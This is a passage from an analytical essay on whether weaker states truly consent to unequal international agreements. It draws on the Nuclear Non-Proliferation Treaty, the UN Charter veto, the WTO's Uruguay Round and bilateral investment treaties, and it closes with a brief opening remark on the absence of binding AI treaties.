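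A second interpretation is that the treaty is collusion between the superpowers. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that widespread non-proliferation is possible only if the superpowers work together to coerce some states. The superpowers lacked the resources to coerce every state, so most had to comply willingly, under something like the grand bargain. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. On their account, the collusion and the bargain are parts of the same system, so evidence that most states gained doesn't rule out that a few were coerced.

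The joint drafts and the shared vote count of May 1968 fit this theory well. So does the pressure on West Germany and Japan, both of which could have built a bomb. Cooperation between the superpowers also affected states that nobody threatened. During the Cold War, a government that disliked one superpower's terms could often turn to the other, but on the NPT both offered the same text. Still, the Soviet Union could not make even its ally Romania support the draft in Geneva, and India refused both superpowers.

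In 1967, India's representative in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, compared the treaty to apartheid. He said that states with civilian programmes could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. He was objecting mainly to limits on civilian technology, a narrower complaint than later uses of the phrase suggest. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, its foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, defended the tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

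Hamidi thinks the phrase "nuclear apartheid" has helped states justify their own weapons more than it has promoted equality. Pakistan, for instance, complains of nuclear apartheid but wants recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. Hamidi also shows that non-nuclear states helped create the distinction they later criticised. In Geneva, Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", and Polish and Swedish delegates spoke of a "non-nuclear club". These states were trying to make non-nuclear status a source of pride and influence, but in doing so they helped make the two classes seem natural.

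Non-nuclear states helped create the treaty's categories, which is some evidence that they were not simply victims. It doesn't show that they accepted a permanent division, since many of them were asking for disarmament to end it. The comparison with apartheid is flawed because Black South Africans never agreed to apartheid and could not withdraw from it, whereas governments chose whether to ratify the NPT. The comparison is closer for people whose governments did not represent them.

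Conservative critics dismiss complaints about unfairness as an excuse for seeking the bomb. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in building one make the same complaints. These states object that allies of the nuclear powers enjoy protection that others lack, that nobody enforces disarmament the way the IAEA and the Security Council enforce non-proliferation, that inspections fall mainly on one class of states, and that nuclear suppliers are reinterpreting the right to civilian technology.

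Tannenwald thinks an unequal rule can be acceptable if there is a principled reason for it. In the NPT, that reason is the exchange of non-proliferation for disarmament. If the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals merely because it suits them, that reason no longer holds, even though the ratifications remain valid.

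## Studies of bargaining between strong and weak states

A government that disliked the NPT in 1968 could hope that the treaty would fail if enough others refused it. Small states lose that hope when the strongest states can go ahead without them. They may then join an agreement willingly and still end up worse off than before anyone proposed it.

### Going it alone

Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, attributed this outcome to "go-it-alone power". Suppose two great powers and a smaller third state each get a payoff of 5 from the status quo, and the two powers are considering forming a regime.

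| Situation | Each great power gets | The third state gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | 5 | 5 |
| The powers form a regime without the third state | 7 | 2 |
| The third state joins the regime | 8 | 3 |

The powers go ahead because the regime gives them 7 rather than 5. The third state would like to keep its 5, but the powers have removed that option, so it joins and gets 3 rather than staying out and getting 2. Nobody has threatened it, and it has no reason to leave later, since leaving would give it only 2. Someone who looked only at its decision to join would conclude that the regime benefits it by 1, when the regime has left it 2 worse off than before.

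This happens only under certain conditions. The powers must do better with a regime of their own than under the status quo. If their own regime would give them only 4 each, the third state could keep its 5 by refusing, and its agreement to any treaty would be good evidence that the treaty benefited it. The regime must also harm outsiders, as a trade bloc does when its members start buying from one another instead of from non-members. The third state's payoff from joining must lie between the 2 it would get if excluded and the 5 it gets under the status quo. Finally, the losers must be unable to restore the old arrangement or build a rival one.

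The three states together get 15 from the status quo and 19 once all of them have joined, so the two powers could compensate the third state and still come out ahead. But the third state's membership is worth only 1 to each power, so together they would never pay more than 2 for it, and even that would only bring the third state back to what it had under the status quo.

Gruber applied the argument to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States and Canada already had a free trade agreement when the talks with Mexico began, so Mexico's alternative to NAFTA was a US market in which Canadian exporters had an advantage over Mexican ones. But Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, also wanted a treaty that would make his economic reforms hard to reverse. He may have preferred NAFTA even to the situation before the Canadian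 agreement, in which case Mexico was not one of Gruber's losers. The same difficulty affects most uses of the model, because governments seldom record how they would rank a status quo they can't return to.

The NPT fits the model poorly because a country outside the treaty still benefits when its neighbours give up nuclear weapons. Spain, which didn't join until 1987, was probably safer because West Germany and Italy had joined. Outsiders lost mainly when other governments deliberately penalised them for staying out, the kind of pressure that the collusion theory of the NPT describes.

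### The veto at San Francisco

About fifty delegations met in San Francisco in April 1945 to write the United Nations Charter. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, reconstructs their dispute over the veto from the conference records and later histories. The draft allowed each permanent member of the Security Council to block any non-procedural decision. In the League of Nations, which the UN was to replace, most decisions had needed the agreement of every member present, so the smaller states were giving up a veto that the great powers would keep.

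Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto on military action, since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". Debate began on 17 May, when New Zealand asked the conference's four sponsors exactly which decisions the veto covered. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, reported that only Britain answered. France might have led the opposition. Before the conference it had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, but it changed its mind, and the campaign against the veto gradually collapsed.

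The smaller states did help secure the council's freedom to discuss a dispute without a veto. Their 23 written questions to the sponsors exposed a disagreement among the great powers. The Soviet Union wanted the veto to cover even discussion, and the United States did not. When an American envoy raised this with Stalin on 6 June, Stalin called the matter insignificant and gave way. Another question backfired. When the smaller states asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural, the sponsors replied that the veto would apply to that decision too.

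Evatt also proposed an amendment to keep the veto out of the peaceful settlement of disputes. *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945) records 10 votes for and 20 against, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, though they had declared support for Australia's general position. The committee approved the veto itself by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions and only Colombia and Cuba against. At least 10 of the 30 had not opposed Evatt's amendment, so the final vote probably overstates how many governments liked the text.

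The great powers had warned the other states that there would be no United Nations without the veto. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates. He told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter. On another occasion he plainly described go-it-alone power, remarking that the United States could "make an alliance with Great Britain and Russia and be done with it".

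James doubts that the result was inevitable. The number of vetoes and their scope remained open until late in the talks, and Stalin's quick retreat suggests that the great powers had not fixed all their demands. But James thinks Connally was right that the three strongest states would not have joined without a veto. Australia's delegates, Forde and Evatt, reported a wish to avoid any step that might make Russia leave the conference or refuse to sign, and Evatt assured his government that Australia would work to preserve the Charter "to the end". Given this policy, Australia could not credibly threaten to walk out.

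Most of the smaller states probably still ended up better off than before, unlike the third state in the example. Their equal vetoes in the League had been worth little, since Japan had used its veto to block condemnation of its invasion of Manchuria. The great powers had something that everyone else needed, and they held out for favourable terms.

Governments later disagreed about whether they had been free to refuse. When the General Assembly debated the veto in November 1946, Connally described the permanent members as trustees for all the others, according to the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946). New Zealand's representative said that his country had accepted the Charter under pressure and would abide by it. Several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that pressure explained their abstentions in San Francisco. Yet according to the United Nations record of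 another debate, a delegate from an abstaining country said that Colombia and Cuba had had "the strength and the good fortune" to vote against.

### Leaving the old trade agreement

The Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994) is closer to Gruber's example. The members of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) decided by consensus, so any of them could block a proposal. The United States and the European Community wanted new agreements on intellectual property and services, and only weak limits on their own farm subsidies. Most developing countries had long opposed much of this.

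Richard Steinberg's 2002 study of GATT bargaining, on which Christiano relies, explains how the United States and the European Community got their way. They left GATT 1947, including more than forty years of tariff-cutting agreements, and re-created it as GATT 1994 within the new World Trade Organization. Other countries, including developing ones, could keep the benefits of the old agreements only by accepting the whole new package, an arrangement known as the single undertaking. The United States and the Community produced about half the world's output, so they could manage with only each other's markets far better than most countries could manage without theirs.

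Steinberg found that governments launched trade rounds by bargaining under the formal rules but closed them by using their economic power. To measure the results, he drew on studies comparing the tariff cuts each country gave and received, adjusted for the amount of trade affected. The United States received deeper cuts than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper cuts than they received. He also cited computer simulations of how whole economies adjust to a change in trade rules, which predicted that rich countries would gain disproportionately and that some developing countries would lose income, at least in the short run.

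These figures don't show that every developing country ended up worse off than before. A country that cuts its tariffs more than its partners do has made a poor bargain by negotiators' standards, but its consumers may benefit from cheaper imports. It is also hard to model the value of the WTO's stronger dispute settlement system, which gave small countries a way to challenge large ones. That system later constrained the United States enough to cause resentment there. Goldstein and Sykes trace America's informal exit from the WTO partly to the organization's activist appeals body and partly to the single undertaking, which the United States had promoted. The countries that lost income in the models are the best candidates for Gruber's third state. For the others, the evidence mainly shows that the gains were divided unevenly.

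Some of the imbalance also came from poor organisation, which the weaker side could correct. During the Uruguay Round, rich countries used small concessions to draw developing countries out of their coalitions one at a time. The coalitions have since become stronger. In 2001 they obtained a declaration that the intellectual property agreement should not stop governments from protecting public health. They could not force rich countries to cut farm subsidies, but Christiano credits them with deadlocking the next round when the alternative was another bad agreement.

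### Competing for investors

Weak states can also lose the option of keeping the status quo because of what other weak states do. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, and most recent treaties let an investor take the host government to binding arbitration. Most of these treaties are between a rich country and a poor one, so in practice the poor country takes on most of the risk.

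Guzman (1998), in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, asked why developing countries signed bilateral investment treaties after opposing a rule that protected foreign investors. That rule of international law required governments that seized foreign property to pay "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. Developing countries campaigned against it at the United Nations and had defeated it by the mid-1970s. Yet by July 1996 there were 1,010 bilateral investment treaties, most of which protected investors more strongly than the old rule.

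Guzman argued that a policy can be good for one developing country and bad for all of them together. Suppose two countries compete for factories. A country without a treaty keeps more of the value of each factory, because it can still raise taxes or tighten regulations after the owner has built there. Owners therefore prefer a country that has signed a treaty.

| Who signs | Factories | Value of each factory to its host | Total benefit |
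| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country | 4 each | 3 | 12 each |
| Only one country | 8 for the signer, 1 for the other | 2 for the signer, 3 for the other | 16 for the signer, 3 for the other |
| Both countries | 5 each | 1 | 5 each |

Each country does better by signing, whatever the other does. It gets 16 instead of 12 if the other doesn't sign, and 5 instead of 3 if the other does. So both sign, and each gets 5 instead of the 12 it would have had if neither had signed. The number of factories rises from 8 to 10, but the two countries have bid against each other until a factory is worth little to its host. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

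The conclusion depends on how much investment would have come without treaties. If only 2 factories would have come, one to each country, each would have got 3 without the treaties and 5 with them, so signing would have helped both. Guzman offered no data on this and said it needed further research. He thought it plausible that investors would readily switch from one poor country to another, but that cheap labour and natural resources would keep most of them from giving up on poor countries altogether. He also argued that no other theory explained why governments had opposed the old rule together and accepted stricter ones separately.

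*The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* disputes the comparison of signing bilateral investment treaties to a prisoner's dilemma. Countries signed at different times from 1959 onwards and could see what others had done. They also gained from belonging to a single network of similar treaties, so a new member did not simply take investment from the rest.

A more serious problem for Guzman's theory is that few investors seem to have cared about the treaties. Poulsen, in *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy*, reviews surveys of companies going back to a World Bank report of 1991, which concluded that the treaties played a negligible role, if any, in decisions about where to invest. There were exceptions, such as a gas project in Venezuela for which Shell reportedly wanted treaty protection. But Monebhurrun points out in *Essay on Unequal Treaties and Modernity*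 that Brazil had ratified no investment treaty by 2014 and still attracted plenty of foreign investment. If the surveys are right, governments that signed because they believed they were competing for investment, as Guzman's theory holds, gained much less than they expected.

### What officials knew about the risks

In October 2001 Pakistan's law secretary learned that a Swiss company was claiming more than $110 million from the government under an investment treaty. He asked the attorney general, Makhdoom Ali Khan, how this was possible. Khan was a leading expert on international law, but he had to look up such treaties on Google. He found no record of negotiations with Switzerland and no sign that parliament had ever discussed the treaty. Pakistan eventually won the case.

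Poulsen (2011), in *Sacrificing Sovereignty by Chance*, opens with Khan's story and investigates how typical it was. He combined archival research with statistics on treaty signings and more than 100 interviews with people who worked on investment treaties. He found that governments rarely compared costs and benefits carefully. Many officials overestimated how much investment the treaties would bring and regarded signing as a token of goodwill. The statistics were consistent with the interviews, showing that developing countries signed fewer treaties after investors first brought a claim against them and reacted less strongly to claims against other countries in their region. *When the claim hits* (2013) compares this with how individuals ignore unlikely but serious dangers until they can recall a vivid example.

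The risks were large. By 2015 investors had filed more than 600 known claims against nearly 100 states. A 2003 award cost the Czech government more than $350 million, as much as its health budget.

This evidence calls for caution because officials who signed an expensive treaty may prefer to remember that nobody understood it. A government might also react more to a claim against itself than to one against another state because it learns more about its own exposure from that claim. In IISD's *An interview with Lauge Poulsen, author of Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2016), Poulsen says that some developing countries were very well equipped to negotiate, and that others signed for diplomatic reasons or to promote reforms at home. He adds that Western officials, too, may not have foreseen how broadly arbitrators would interpret the treaties.

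The treaties that developing countries made with one another support Poulsen's account. According to Monebhurrun, these countries often copied a rich country's standard text, sometimes because they lacked the expertise to write their own. Superior bargaining power can't explain the copying, because no rich country took part in the negotiations. Singapore, which had the expertise, departed from the European models in many of its treaties.

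### Which defects spoil consent

When stronger states end an existing arrangement, a weaker state's consent to new terms is invalid only if it had a right to what it lost. GATT 1947 allowed its members to withdraw after giving notice, so the United States and the European Community broke no promise by leaving. If they had stayed and threatened to raise tariffs above the agreed limits, they would have been threatening to take away something the other members had a right to. As things were, the developing countries' consent was probably valid and the terms unfair. The case against its validity would be stronger if rich countries had a moral duty to keep their markets open to poor ones, and Christiano's theory gives some support to such a duty.

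Competition among weak states doesn't invalidate their consent. A country that signs an investment treaty because its neighbour has signed one is like a shopkeeper whose rival has cut prices. It is under pressure, but the neighbour was entitled to sign. A rich state that insists on separate talks to keep its partners from joining forces may be exploiting them. The remedy is better terms, which weak states are more likely to get by bargaining together. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a common treaty that protected rivals from an arms race each might otherwise have joined.

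Ignorance is harder to judge because it matters who caused it. If a stronger state conceals what a treaty will do, or encourages a misunderstanding, the weaker state's consent is flawed for the same reason as any consent obtained by fraud. Some poorer countries in the Uruguay Round did not realise how weak the limits on farm subsidies were. Their complaint is about deception if rich governments misled them, and about unfair bargaining if they couldn't afford enough staff to check.

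A state has a weaker excuse for rejecting a treaty's terms if it was careless in agreeing to them. The Vienna Convention lets a state plead a mistake about a fact that was essential to its consent, but not if its own conduct contributed to the mistake. Pakistan's officials could have read their treaty with Switzerland before signing it, and Switzerland was entitled to rely on their signature. But it is less clear that a government agrees to every meaning that arbitrators later find in a vague clause, especially a meaning that neither side foresaw. The non-nuclear states that negotiated the NPT have little basis for such an argument about Article VI, because they knew at the time how little its wording promised.

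## What states have done after joining: withdrawal and protest

North Korea is the only state that has announced it was leaving the NPT. Defenders of the treaty can argue that every other party has kept consenting since it joined, because each had a legal right to leave and didn't use it.

Silence sometimes amounts to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons described a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will move to Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Simmons thought this works only if people know their agreement is at issue, have time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer badly for objecting. If board members would lose their jobs for objecting, the chairman could infer very little from their silence.

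Governments know they are parties to the NPT, and the treaty contains a procedure for leaving. Whether their silence counts as consent therefore depends mainly on what would happen to them if they left.

### The law of withdrawal

The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56, in the text that AALCO reproduces, lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN secretary-general's office replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

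A state can also respond to a material breach, which occurs when another party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. But the remaining parties to a multilateral treaty can terminate it on this ground only unanimously. A single state can at most suspend its own obligations, and only in limited circumstances.

Article X of the NPT gives each party a right to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. The word "decides" leaves the judgment mainly to the departing state, and the other parties cannot block its withdrawal by majority vote. They can still dispute whether its reasons are genuine or related to nuclear weapons, and the state remains responsible for any breach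 it committed while it was a party. The notice period also gives the five nuclear-weapon states three months to organise a response in the Security Council, where each has a veto.

The American lawyer Laurence Helfer found in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that clauses like this are common. States also use them. Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawal is still rare compared with joining. UN records for a different set of 2,579 treaties show 74,255 ratifications and 572 unilateral exits from 1945 to 2010, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

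One announced exit among 191 parties is close to that average, so the NPT's record of keeping its members is unremarkable. We also can't tell from the figures why states stay. We would expect a low exit rate if governments join only treaties that suit them, but also if the consequences of leaving are usually too severe.

### North Korea

North Korea joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with nuclear power stations. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992 and found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea instead gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's lack of impartiality.

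The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" it after talks with the United States. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but that October the two governments made a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

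That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) reports that North Korea accused the United States of threatening it with nuclear war and the IAEA of bias, and assured the Security Council that it would not build nuclear weapons.

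Lawyers disagree about whether North Korea validly withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but doesn't mention suspending one. If North Korea's suspension of its notice in 1993 amounted to revoking it, the country had to wait another three months after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. That objection mattered much less after April 2003, when three months had passed anyway. Other lawyers doubt that a state can use Article X to escape the consequences of breaking its inspection agreement, or that North Korea's reasons met the article's requirements. The other parties have never decided whether North Korea is still a member, and the chair has kept the country's nameplate out of sight at their meetings to avoid the question.

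The IAEA referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a bomb in October 2006. The resolution imposing those sanctions also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. Later resolutions banned its exports of coal, seafood and textiles and limited its oil imports. The council therefore punished North Korea mostly for building the bomb, although the demand for a retraction suggests that the council did not regard withdrawal as an unrestricted right.

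North Korea is a poor guide to what would happen to most states that withdrew. It already traded little with the West, China did not want its government to collapse, and its artillery could hit Seoul. Its rulers could also make ordinary people bear the hardship of sanctions. An elected government with an open economy would probably give in under much less pressure.

### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the shah, and the Islamic Republic has stayed in it since the 1979 revolution despite sanctions and military attack. The Security Council imposed sanctions over Iran's uranium enrichment from 2006, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. They began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The fighting had died down by November, but the conflict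 was unresolved.

The IAEA can no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) links to a report that the dispute is back before the Security Council and that Iran argues the war made inspections impossible.

Iranian politicians have meanwhile been preparing to leave the NPT. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. By 23 November parliament had registered several such bills. Ebrahim Azizi, the head of its national security committee, said parliament could act urgently once the country's leaders agreed, according to RIA Novosti. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said that Iran might leave if the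 war resumed. The leadership had not yet decided, so Iran was still a party.

When two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran's inspected nuclear plants, they gave it as strong a legal case as any state has for withdrawing over extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. But leaving also became more dangerous. Other governments would probably take withdrawal as a sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and it could bring on another attack. Iran's continued membership therefore shows little about what it thinks of the treaty. By staying in, Iran keeps its claim to civilian technology and its complaint about the attacks, and it can still threaten to withdraw.

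Iran's opponents reply that Iran caused the crisis by enriching uranium and breaching its inspection agreement, and the IAEA's board has found it in non-compliance. Even if they are right, a government that stays in the treaty because it fears being bombed hasn't renewed its consent.

### Whether the penalties are fair

The United States has argued for penalties on states that withdraw from the NPT. According to Pretorius and Sauer, these include sanctions, limits on nuclear supplies, and the return of nuclear goods already sold. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA official, wants inspections to continue after a state leaves. Richard Falk and David Krieger answer that an American-led system for denying some states their right to withdraw under Article X would involve unlawful threats and uses of force.

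Some of these penalties take away only what the departing state had no right to keep. If a supplier sold it a reactor on condition that it stayed in the treaty, the supplier can fairly ask for the reactor back. Its neighbours may also have given up weapons because of its promise. These reasons would not justify bombing a state merely for giving lawful notice of withdrawal.

Even a fair penalty for leaving a treaty makes staying weaker evidence of consent. A robber who drops his gun on a police officer's orders hasn't agreed to anything, even if the officer acted properly. Defenders of the NPT can justify penalizing withdrawal by arguing that the treaty needs it, but they can't also cite the small number of withdrawals as proof that members are content.

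### When strong states threaten to leave

An exit clause gives every party the same legal right, but threatening to use it helps some parties far more than others. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates postal services charge one another, because it wanted to charge more for delivering small packages from abroad. Within a year the other members let it set its own rates, and it stayed. A small country's threat to leave would not have worked, because the other members could manage without its mail.

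Strong states also face milder consequences when they leave. In 2002 the United States withdrew from its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences, using a clause worded much like Article X of the NPT, and nobody imposed sanctions on it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* describes how the first Trump administration announced withdrawals from a series of agreements from 2017 onwards. If the United States left the NPT, it would keep its arsenal and its seat on the Security Council.

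A weak state can benefit from threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if others fear what it would do outside the treaty, as North Korea showed in 1993. Tonga would gain nothing from the same threat, because nobody expects it to build a bomb. The right to leave therefore gives the most influence to the states closest to having one.

### Leaving to press for disarmament

Pretorius and Sauer think that non-nuclear-weapon states without a nuclear-armed ally could legitimately leave the NPT to force progress on disarmament. They apply the political theorist David Beetham's three tests of legitimacy. Power must follow the rules, the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled must express consent through their actions. In their view the NPT now fails the second test, because its nuclear and non-nuclear members no longer agree about what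 the disarmament promise means. They say the non-nuclear states accepted the inequality as temporary, but it has become permanent.

The argument for withdrawal also assumes that staying in the treaty is a public endorsement, which leaving would take away. The nuclear-weapon states can cite that endorsement to legitimise their arsenals, even if the other members stay out of habit or fear. Non-nuclear states have tried complaining from within. They won lists of disarmament steps in 1995, 2000 and 2010, but the nuclear-weapon states mostly did not carry them out.

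Pretorius and Sauer have in mind a large group of states that leave the NPT together, all in good standing with the inspectors and bound by another treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The group would cite Article VI as its reason for leaving. North Korea's exit looked like the act of a rogue state, but Pretorius and Sauer expect the stigma of a group withdrawal to fall on the nuclear-armed states. They compare the step to civil disobedience, though withdrawing under Article X would break no law.

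The group would have to name extraordinary events, and fifty years of slow disarmament is hardly extraordinary. It could more plausibly cite the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN report, says the expiry left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

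The Brazilian diplomat Sergio Duarte warns that states that leave the treaty would give up their only leverage over the nuclear powers, the legal commitment in Article VI. Pretorius and Sauer reply that states must weigh this loss against the harm of lending legitimacy to the arsenals by staying. Article VI has produced little leverage since 1995, but a state outside the treaty would have no right under it to demand anything.

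Neighbours of a state that leaves the NPT have more reason to worry, because the standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. Pretorius and Sauer say departing states could attach their agreements to another treaty, which seems feasible if everyone cooperates. They admit that some states might build weapons after leaving, but say the NPT's loss of legitimacy would be to blame, not the exit. That would not reassure a country whose neighbour had just stopped admitting inspectors.

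Pretorius and Sauer make a good case that an orderly collective withdrawal would not wrong the nuclear-weapon states. They are less convincing about whether withdrawal would work, since those states have ignored other kinds of stigma.

Their proposal also makes it harder to treat membership as evidence of contentment. Suppose 80 governments would each gain 3 if they all left together, but any government that left with fewer companions would lose 10. Each will stay unless it is confident that the other 79 are leaving. An outside observer could not distinguish them from 80 governments that are happy with the treaty. This is only a possibility, and Pretorius and Sauer themselves report little official support for withdrawal, partly because governments fear that it would lead to more nuclear-armed states.

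### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Many non-nuclear states have protested by making another treaty. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021. By 30 November 2026, allAfrica reported, it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the absentees, including all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan.

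The parties ended their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News reports that they did not settle how to fund it long term.

Joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is better evidence of a state's views than joining the NPT. Before the treaty took effect, the United States urged governments to withdraw their support, so the states that joined acted against a great power's wishes. They also accepted a stricter rule on leaving, which requires twelve months' notice and bars a party from leaving while it is fighting a war. These governments evidently don't mind promising again, in firmer terms, never to have nuclear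 weapons. They object that the NPT leaves five states free to keep theirs.

A country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally gives up little by signing the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and some governments may have signed mainly to please voters. The absence of NATO members shows that they want American protection, but a government could want that and still think it unfair that the NPT lets some states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

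Supporters describe the ban as a way of carrying out Article VI, and its text reaffirms the NPT's importance. Pretorius and Sauer call the ban "a form of exit without exiting". Its supporters have stayed in the NPT but rejected the idea that any state is entitled to a nuclear arsenal, so we can't simply count them as consenting to the whole NPT or as refusing it.

### The 2026 review conference

The failure of the NPT's review conference in May 2026 might seem better evidence of discontent. Diplomats from 130 states took part. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus.

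Viet said that one very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected plants. The United States and Iran had quarrelled since the first day, when the United States opposed Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

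The two earlier conferences also failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues.

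None of these conferences failed because the have-nots revolted against the haves. Consensus gives every party a veto, so one or two governments can block agreement even when the rest are fairly satisfied. Likewise, an agreed document wouldn't prove that everyone was happy. The repeated failures do weaken the argument that dissatisfied members can get what they want by complaining, since the conferences where they complain can't produce results even on matters most of them support. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

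### How protest can stabilise what it opposes

Earlier protests suggest that success might not have changed much either. Egeland studied disarmament diplomacy from 1968 to 2017 and found that its institutions expanded in three periods, 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17, each after a crisis in which non-nuclear states challenged the nuclear order. He argues that these states sought recognition as equals and that the new institutions gave them some of it.

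In 1978, the UN General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament. Afterwards, the negotiating committee in Geneva admitted more members, and the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their permanent chairmanship. These changes gave non-nuclear states a better place in the talks, but the talks didn't reduce the arsenals. According to Egeland, no government has ever dismantled a warhead as a direct result of multilateral negotiations.

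He concludes that protest through institutions helped preserve nuclear inequality, because each round of reform restored enough confidence for the hierarchy to continue. He thinks the ban treaty may break this pattern because it rejects the hierarchy altogether.

Egeland's history clearly shows that reforms calmed the protesters. It is harder to show that the hierarchy would have weakened without the reforms, because it also rests on the weapons themselves. But his finding casts doubt on the common argument by defenders of the NPT that governments that keep attending its conferences must accept it. If those governments attended to object, their presence is also evidence of protest.

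### What long membership shows

NPT membership can still be evidence that a state accepts the treaty, particularly if the state joined late and could have stayed out. Brazil stayed outside the treaty for three decades and joined in 1998 under an elected government. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined in 1991. Outside pressure and the hope of better relations with the West may have influenced both, but each had shown that it could refuse to join.

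States have also taken on duties that the NPT does not impose. More than 140 have agreed to IAEA inspections beyond the standard ones, and most countries in Latin America, Africa and the South Pacific have joined regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out. Governments that joined the NPT only out of fear would have had little reason to go this far, though some nuclear suppliers prefer customers that accept the extra inspections.

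This conduct is evidence that most non-nuclear-weapon states sincerely accept the rule against acquiring nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence that they accept the five exemptions, because a state cannot keep the rule and reject the exemptions without leaving the NPT. In 2017, when governments could vote for the rule without the exemptions, 122 did.

A regular vote on renewal would be better evidence of consent than continued membership, provided no government suffered for voting against it. The NPT's parties had one chance to decide on renewal, when the original 25-year term ended, but they used it to make the treaty permanent.

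## What draft AI agreements would ask of smaller states

By early December 2026, no binding treaty limited who may develop advanced AI or own the chips it needs. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, sets no such limits.

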